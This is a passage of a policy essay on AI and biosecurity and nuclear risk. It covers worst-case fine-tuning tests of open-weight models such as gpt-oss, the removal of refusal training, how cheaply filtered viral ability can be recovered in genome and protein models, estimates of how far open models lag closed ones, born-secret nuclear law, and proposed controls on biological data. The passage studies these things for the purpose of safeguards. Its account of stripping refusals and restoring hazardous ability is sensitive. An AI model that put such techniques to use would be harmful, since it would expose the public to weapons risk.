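Moonshot's task was also harder than removing a list of facts, because it wanted to keep the model's general programming ability, which hacking depends on. Evaluators have no good way to tell whether a skill like hacking is hidden or absent. Deeb and Roger's test requires separate facts, where learning one does not help with the others, but practice at finding one software flaw can teach a model to find others.

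## Models whose weights can be copied

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Until it published them, Moonshot could add a filter, block a suspicious user or withdraw the model. After publication, these measures would affect only people who kept using its service.

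### Which safeguards a download leaves out

The developer of a closed-weight model can vet its users and give a less restricted version only to those it approves. It can also run filters, review flagged conversations and ban users. When testers find a weakness, the developer can fix it for everyone at once, as Google apparently did when it added a filter to Gemini. All these measures run on the developer's computers and are separate from the weights.

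Someone who downloads the weights can run the model privately or use a company that hosts it, which may add its own filters. The developer cannot see what these users ask. If the developer later publishes a safer version, it cannot recall copies of the old one, so people can keep using them.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but users can remove it with further training. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. The same model had refused more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than any other open-weight model.

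The test before release is the last one that can change the decision to publish the weights. It has to account for what people could modify the model to do, including with tools that don't exist yet, so STREAM asks developers of open-weight models to look 12 to 24 months ahead. Keeping the questions secret still makes the score more trustworthy, but a developer that misreads the score cannot correct the mistake after release.

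### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and say they had little prior work to draw on. Developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

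The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They did not release the altered models and published only a general description of the method.

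OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High", the level OpenAI considers seriously dangerous. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models in general.

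To answer the first question, the researchers compared the altered models with o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four SecureBio tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on every hacking test. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

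For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered gpt-oss generally scored highest, but often by a small margin.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

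Testing the released version of a model can reveal little about what an altered version can do. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

The study also casts doubt on mild data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. *Deep Ignorance* found much larger effects, but its filters were meant to remove the dangerous subject almost completely.

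### How reassuring the gpt-oss result is

The result is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, and a model that roughly matched o3 could have been well below the danger level or only just below it. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven too, because the researchers altered only their own model, gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with the others. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. But the study did not measure how dangerous the existing open-weight models could become if altered.

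Judging a release by how much risk it adds could also let open-weight models reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, if each developer publishes a model because a rival's is almost as capable. Each step would look acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

They also list reasons a real attacker might get better results. Their training sets were small, their software for running the model as an agent was simple, and restoring the filtered biology text might have helped. Repeated attempts could also help. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker working unseen on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably get caught.

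Moonshot's 2026 comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version measured how much hacking ability the filtering removed. It was not a worst-case test, which would measure how much of that ability an attacker could restore.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published no results on hacking ability or safeguards for its GLM-5.2 model, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying the release of the next version's weights to complete safety work. A delay like this gives a developer time to run a worst-case test while it can still act on the result.

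### A genome model trained without human viruses

Specialised biology models raise the same problem, because their developers often publish the weights. Evo 2 is a model of DNA that can predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences. The nonprofit Arc Institute built it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) states that the model's parameters, code and training data are open.

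Evo 2's developers tried to make the model safe by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says that the team "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens. The exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, at least in the version they released.

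Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training could partly reverse this. On one prediction task about a human virus that the model had never seen, the retrained version scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original version did no better than chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The researchers withheld their code and some details of their method because of the information hazard.

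That is modest evidence of recovered ability. The retrained model also got better at predicting the sequences of 12 unseen human viruses, but its advantage over a control version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues did not test whether the model could write dangerous sequences. They also had no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

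Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, later made the missing comparison for protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them and left other abilities largely intact. Further training then restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

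The average effect of filtering also hid large differences between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three-quarters of the drop in performance at predicting viral protein sequences. On another task, performance on some families showed almost no drop.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attack on the tamper-resistant models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for one run of 10,000 training steps, if the attacker already had suitable text. Their results suggest that the cost rises with model size. In their experiments, larger models also needed more retraining as a share of their original training, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

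At these prices, computing is not much of a barrier. An attacker still needs the right data and enough skill to use it, so GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers without blocking them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the most dangerous new data through Biosecurity Data Levels. Pre-release tests of a filtered biology model should therefore include retraining it on data that outsiders could plausibly obtain. A 2026 commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, likewise argues that pre-release tests should account for what a model could gain from additional data.

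### How far open-weight models trail

Restricting a dangerous ability in a closed-weight model delays access to that ability until an open-weight model has it too. Researchers estimate this delay by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open models do now.

Estimates put open-weight models only months behind in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. SecureBio gives a lag of around four months. Epoch AI found the same average for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests.

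The estimates for hacking range more widely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. In July, AISI had compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

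| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| SecureBio, July 2026 | General | Not specified | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
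| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates conflict on whether open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability. Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different models, months and tests, and AISI got two different results for one model by varying the length of the task. Longer tasks also require planning and persistence, so a model may fail them for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of hacking.

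The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Leaked questions could explain the difference, as could developers concentrating on the skills that public tests measure. CAISI saw a similar pattern in programming, where GLM-5.2 scored 12 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known public test and 19 points below it on a private one that CAISI had written. Estimates based mainly on public tests may therefore understate the lag.

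Other choices push the estimates in the opposite direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. If a developer keeps a closed model private for months before releasing it, a lag counted from the release date understates how long the developer has had that ability.

### How much time restriction buys

A lag of three or four months is long enough to evaluate a model thoroughly and repair some software. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. Six or seven months would give them nearly twice as long as the general estimates suggest.

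A model half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders who use that half-year to find flaws also have to get the fixes onto people's computers.

In June 2026, restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos still withheld a substantial ability. On CAISI's test of writing attacks on browser software, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. AISI also cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that Mythos Preview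 and GPT-5.5 made that spring.

Biology is harder to judge, because the general and hacking estimates do not measure it. But the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both biology and hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind leading American ones and refused none of the tasks.

OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. If biological knowledge follows the general pattern, open-weight models may have had comparable biological ability since May 2026, which allows for a ten-month lag, the longest in any of these estimates. However, OpenAI's classification was partly a matter of judgement. An evaluator could check by giving the same restricted biology questions to ChatGPT Agent and the best current open-weight models, with refusals removed from all of them.

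A few months to prepare also help less in biology than in software. A company can repair a program in days, but developing a vaccine or changing how laboratories screen orders for DNA usually takes much longer.

### Testing without the developer's consent

Evaluators can keep test questions private much more easily when a model's weights are published. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI did not need permission from Z.ai or DeepSeek, and neither company could record the questions. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, CAISI had to send its questions through cloud services.

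When evaluators run a model themselves, a mistake in the setup can lower its scores. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two public tests and reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported. It also used a compressed version of the weights that appeared to match the one Z.ai offers its own users. Any evaluator who reports a low score from a downloaded model should make a similar check.

CAISI's private tests included 30 openly malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as an agent without an openly malicious purpose. It answered the biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. In the biology test, CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

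CAISI could have learned more from GLM-5.2's weights. It left the model's refusal training in place and acknowledged that its safeguard results therefore measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. With the weights on its own servers, CAISI could have removed the refusals, graded the biology answers for accuracy, and retrained the model as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, all without the developer's help.

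The main drawback of waiting for published weights is that the tests come too late to influence the release. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights, and AISI likewise planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had released it. Such tests can still warn businesses and help defenders prepare. An evaluator who tests earlier, through the developer's service, may affect the release decision but risks exposing the questions. A developer could resolve this by giving a government tester the weights a few weeks before everyone else, and would risk little because it intends to publish them anyway.

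Scores for downloaded models also stay valid for longer. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, unlike a service such as Gemini, stays the same until its user alters it, so another laboratory can repeat a test on the same model years later.

Much of the research on suppressing knowledge also depends on open weights. For example, Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments needed the weights of Llama 3, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Researchers can do much of this work on older or smaller models, so this research is a weaker argument for publishing the weights of the most capable models.

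## Knowledge that is already public

Published facts, like downloaded model weights, cannot be withdrawn. Much of the knowledge relevant to weapons is already in print, scattered across journals, patents, theses and old government reports. Attackers have struggled to use it partly because finding and combining the pieces takes expertise and time. Language models are good at this work. Even the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could use papers they had not been trained on when the text was in the prompt.

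Secrecy can still protect unpublished findings. It is less clear whether secrecy can protect a new combination of published findings, though US law on nuclear weapons has applied secrecy to both since 1946.

### Secret from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, set up a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Other information becomes secret only after an official decides it needs protection, but anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a rule known as "born secret" or "born classified".

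The Atomic Energy Act's rule on Restricted Data applies to private citizens as well as government staff. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, a person could work out a piece of Restricted Data alone and then have no right to possess it because they lacked a security clearance. The Act forbids passing such information to unauthorised people, but it doesn't forbid producing it.

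Energy Department regulations softened the rule in 1998. Privately produced information now becomes Restricted Data only if the secretary or deputy secretary personally decides so in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

For decades publishers and companies mostly did as the government asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

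### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that his information was publicly available, but that the article combined it in a way that revealed an idea not widely known at the time. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A federal judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, blocking publication while the case continued.

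The government dropped the lawsuit because others had published essentially the same information, and the injunction ended without a final ruling in the case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court might otherwise have had to decide whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, which is still an open question.

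The government's argument in the 1979 Progressive case resembles Bostrom's reason for keeping some test questions secret even when their contents are public. But the secret in that case lasted only until someone else pieced together the same information, and AI may shorten that time. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government had asked AI companies to pause such work.

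### Designing a bomb from public sources

From 1964 to 1967, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. To test how much people could learn from public information, it asked a few young physicists, who had doctorates but no experience with weapons, to design a nuclear explosive using only public sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and weapons specialists worked out what would have happened and sent back the result.

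The specialists judged the finished design credible. Two of the physicists later recalled that a senior researcher eventually told them it would have worked. The laboratory described the experiment in a classified report, and large parts of the version it released decades later are blacked out. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the verdict, and the same is true for anyone reading about a classified test of an AI model.

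The experiment is still a good template for such tests. People with only public sources did the work, and people with secret knowledge graded it. The graders could therefore measure what the open literature could yield without revealing the secret answer to anyone. The NNSA specialists who tested Claude could judge its answers in much the same way.

The Nth Country Experiment had two weaknesses that an evaluator should avoid or at least report. Specialists' replies replaced experiments that a country working alone would have had to carry out, so the physicists had more help than "public sources alone" suggests. The task also ended with a design on paper, so it didn't test whether they could obtain the uranium or plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs, told the Senate in 1945 that obtaining this material had been harder than building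 the bomb.

Because the physicists produced a credible design without secrets in the 1960s, a model that did the same today would not have proved that it had learned any. Its contribution would be the time and training it saved. The physicists had doctorates and took nearly three years, so a fair test would compare people of a given background with and without the model, and record how long each group needed.

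### Could a model's output be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the born-secret rule may well apply to AI. If a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could count as Restricted Data even if the model derived everything from public text, as Morland did. The developer would then be communicating the information to whoever asked.

When a developer runs a closed-weight model behind effective filters, such as the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA, perhaps only the model's outputs could be Restricted Data. An open-weight model has no such barrier. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights, the weights, or the part that holds the information, might be secret from the moment training put it there, and publishing them could then be a crime.

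To convict someone, the government would have to show that they intended to injure the United States, or at least had reason to believe the information would be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson think this may be easier than it sounds. In the Progressive case, the judge assumed the magazine had reason to believe this once the information had proved potentially harmful. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models might soon help people make weapons, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings.

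Their claim that there is "a high chance" that a model's developer would be liable goes further than the precedent supports. The Progressive ruling came from a single trial court, binds no other court and decided only a preliminary question. Under the 1998 regulations, a model's answer, if it counts as privately produced information, would apparently not become Restricted Data until the energy secretary or deputy secretary signed a decision. American law would also be hard to enforce against developers abroad, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

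Evaluators face a more immediate legal risk than most users because they try to draw out the answers the law covers. An evaluator without a clearance who succeeded might have no right to keep the transcript or show it to a colleague who could check it. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to request an evaluation, since only the largest companies can rely on informal contacts with officials. Until then, outside evaluators have good reason to leave detailed nuclear questions to the NNSA.

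Zhang and Henderson end by doubting the whole approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified the work. They write that if ordinary people have models that can do the same, it may be better to focus on later steps than on the information.

### Controls on new biological data

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Scientists publish most of their results, and US guidance encourages federally funded researchers to deposit their data in open repositories. The guidance also allows sensitive data to be protected, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), so some restriction would be consistent with existing policy.

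In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a narrow form of control called Biosecurity Data Levels. The name is borrowed from the older biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with a microbe. The five data levels sort pathogen data by how much they would probably help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus that spreads more easily. Each level keeps the controls of the one below.

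| Level | Condition for access | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None required; covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | Managed access | Records of who used the data and why, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| 3 | Approval of the particular use | Use inside a secure research environment, with decoy records to reveal intruders |
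| 4 | Screening in advance | The same, with closer monitoring of users |

In a secure research environment, scientists send in code to analyze the data but never receive a copy of the data. The machines are isolated, and staff check every result before it leaves. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet used such systems for large-scale AI training, which would need far more computing power.

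Scientists could use the environment to train a model on the most hazardous data, but they could not take the weights out. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the restrictions might still help open-weight models in general, because developers have less reason to withhold a model's weights if attackers cannot get the data they would need to retrain it.

The controls would cover only newly created data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that trying to remove published data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that rely on it. Most of the data for future biology models does not exist yet, and governments are helping to create more of it. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to build AI systems trained on huge scientific datasets, as Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity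 blind spot* (2026).

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. They try to avoid the faults they found in earlier systems for overseeing research. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would apply to private companies, whereas much US biosafety policy binds only institutions that take government money. The Board would define the levels precisely, because under earlier policies scientists had to judge whether a result was "reasonably anticipated", and they disagreed about what qualified.

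More than a hundred researchers endorsed controls on some biological data after a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They endorsed the general idea, so their support is not evidence that these five levels are right.

### Does a dangerous ability need closely related data?

The proposal assumes that a model can learn a dangerous ability only from data closely related to that ability. Some evidence supports this. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data, and Evo 2 showed a similar loss of ability.

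These results show that removing certain data weakens a model, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that other data might supply the same ability. They expect the most sensitive data to matter most because living things are so complex that a model should struggle to predict how a pathogen behaves from basic information alone. Yet several models already make useful predictions from less sensitive data than the upper levels would protect. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the levels will need revision if large models turn out to generalise well from such data.

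Evaluators could test whether withholding one level of data prevents models from gaining a dangerous ability. They would train a series of increasingly large models on everything except that data, then measure the ability in each. The restriction would be helping if the ability stayed near chance as the models grew, but would only delay the ability if it rose steadily. Evaluators could start with harmless stand-ins, then run the real test in a secure research environment. Bloomfield and colleagues call for studies of this general kind and describe their own levels as hypotheses.

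The levels also leave a gap because they apply only to new data. Researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by retraining it on the genetic sequences of human viruses, which are already in public databases. Controls on new data would not have stopped them. At most, the levels can prevent future models from going well beyond what today's public data allows.

The levels would also do little about chatbots, because they apply to datasets used to train biology models, and a general language model learns mostly from prose. An AI agent that reads fifty published papers and combines their methods would not need any of the data the levels protect.

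### Managed access to biology tools

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which NTI published in January 2026, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a companion idea, to control the tools instead of the data. They sort tools by how far someone could misuse them and set a different condition for each kind of access.

| Risk of the tool | To download the full model | To use it through a hosted service |
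|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, the condition is always easier for a hosted service, because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place. At level 2, staff might only confirm an institutional email address. At level 4, they would look at grant documents or contact someone else at the applicant's institution.

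A hosted service can also reach more people than a download, since its users don't need their own powerful computers or much programming skill. But checks on users' legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich, established universities. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to review applications.

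The two proposals depend on each other. Anyone with a tool's code, its training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so restricting the weights achieves little if the data is public.

Both also depend on evaluations that are still immature. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning risk levels to tools, and that many developers lack the expertise or money for a full assessment. They offer a list of misuse scenarios and warning signs as a starting point. One warning sign is that a tool uses new experimental data, the kind of data Bloomfield and colleagues want to control.

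### The cost to open science

In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees doubts that university researchers will adopt managed access. The academic says it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and that most would give no credit for a restricted release. The researcher would also have to maintain the service for years. NTI's suggestion that funders pay for hosting would deal with the maintenance problem but not the lack of credit.

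The same academic raises a harder question in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus infects cells. Vaccine makers were using that work before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen into the upper data levels.

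Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. In January 2020, however, nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and a panel of experts would have had to decide before the evidence was available. An automatic rule, such as leaving all data on a newly discovered human disease open for the first six months, could avoid the delay of waiting for a panel. But nobody could withdraw that data afterwards, even if the disease proved to be rare and the data dangerous. Such a rule would accept some risk of misuse for the sake of a faster response, and the experience of COVID-19 suggests that this is the right choice.

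Controls could also fail if only one country adopted them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that every country with major biology laboratories would eventually have to take part. According to a Lawfare discussion of the proposal, the United States could achieve a good deal alone for now, since most of the data in the upper levels comes from American laboratories.

### What the novice trial shows about information and ability

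Someone who has all the information may still be unable to use it. The best public evidence remains the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed the core tasks.

The failures are more informative than the comparison between people with and without AI. More than nine in ten people in each group did not finish, although they had eight weeks, unlimited attempts, a laboratory already set up and supplied with materials, and at least the public internet apart from AI. Public information was not enough for most of them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or a careful technique look like.

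The trial provides weaker evidence of how much AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of participants without AI finished. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised that rate to roughly 12%.

Far more people succeeded at growing cells. The group with AI had a somewhat higher success rate (68.8% against 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The difference in time was significant, but it is one of many comparisons in the study, so it is suggestive at best.

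SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on choosing which of the supplied materials to combine, a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this right, but only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the lab, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

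But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt with the right materials and the right method. Twelve of the 29, or 41%, succeeded, about twice the earlier rate. The models had often given wrong advice, so part of the barrier that looked like a lack of skill was a lack of correct information.

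The 41% may be too optimistic an estimate for novices in general. People who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench, and those who chose wrongly might have failed there anyway. The reanalysis still shows that evaluators should record where each participant goes wrong. If they record only who finished, they cannot tell whether the model gave bad advice or the person could not follow good advice, and only the first problem will disappear as models improve.

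Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, and that they handle badly written questions better. They did not repeat the trial with people, so nobody knows how much difference the better advice would make. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with added software and tools. Their participants were also beginners at using AI, with four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a photograph for advice.

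Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do with what they know. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), Gamow Labs, a company that works on AI for biology, gave AI agents real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. Such hints would usually have to come from an expert, so the same model may help experts much more than novices. The test has only 20 tasks, and its criteria are based on what the original laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice.

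### Data, skill or materials

Bloomfield and colleagues think that controls on data may be among the most effective measures available, because computing and programming help are now cheap, while good biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. There is some historical support for this view. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a material they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the American result may have delayed the German programme by years.

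Missing publications can also reveal what is being kept secret. A Soviet physicist noticed how few papers on the atomic nucleus were appearing in American journals and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. Restrictions in biology could likewise draw attention to a particular line of research if they were narrow enough.

The case for controlling new data is strongest for specialised biology models, which depend on large datasets that few laboratories can produce. Such controls are also easy to reverse, because the Board can open a data level if evaluators find that restricting it protects nothing, whereas nobody can close a dataset that has been online for a year. The controls do hinder research, but they affect a small share of data, and faster decisions and public money for secure research environments would reduce the harm.

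The objection that controls come too late is much stronger for knowledge already in papers and textbooks. The remaining barriers to misuse are skill and materials, and skill is the less dependable barrier because models are giving better advice.

Materials are harder for a model to supply than information. Companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers. When a sequence resembles a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello note that these checks are stricter than any they propose for AI tools. The checks work wherever the customer got the design, although a biology model might help someone disguise a dangerous sequence. Evaluators could therefore test whether a model helps people get past the screening, using harmless sequences and with the companies' consent.
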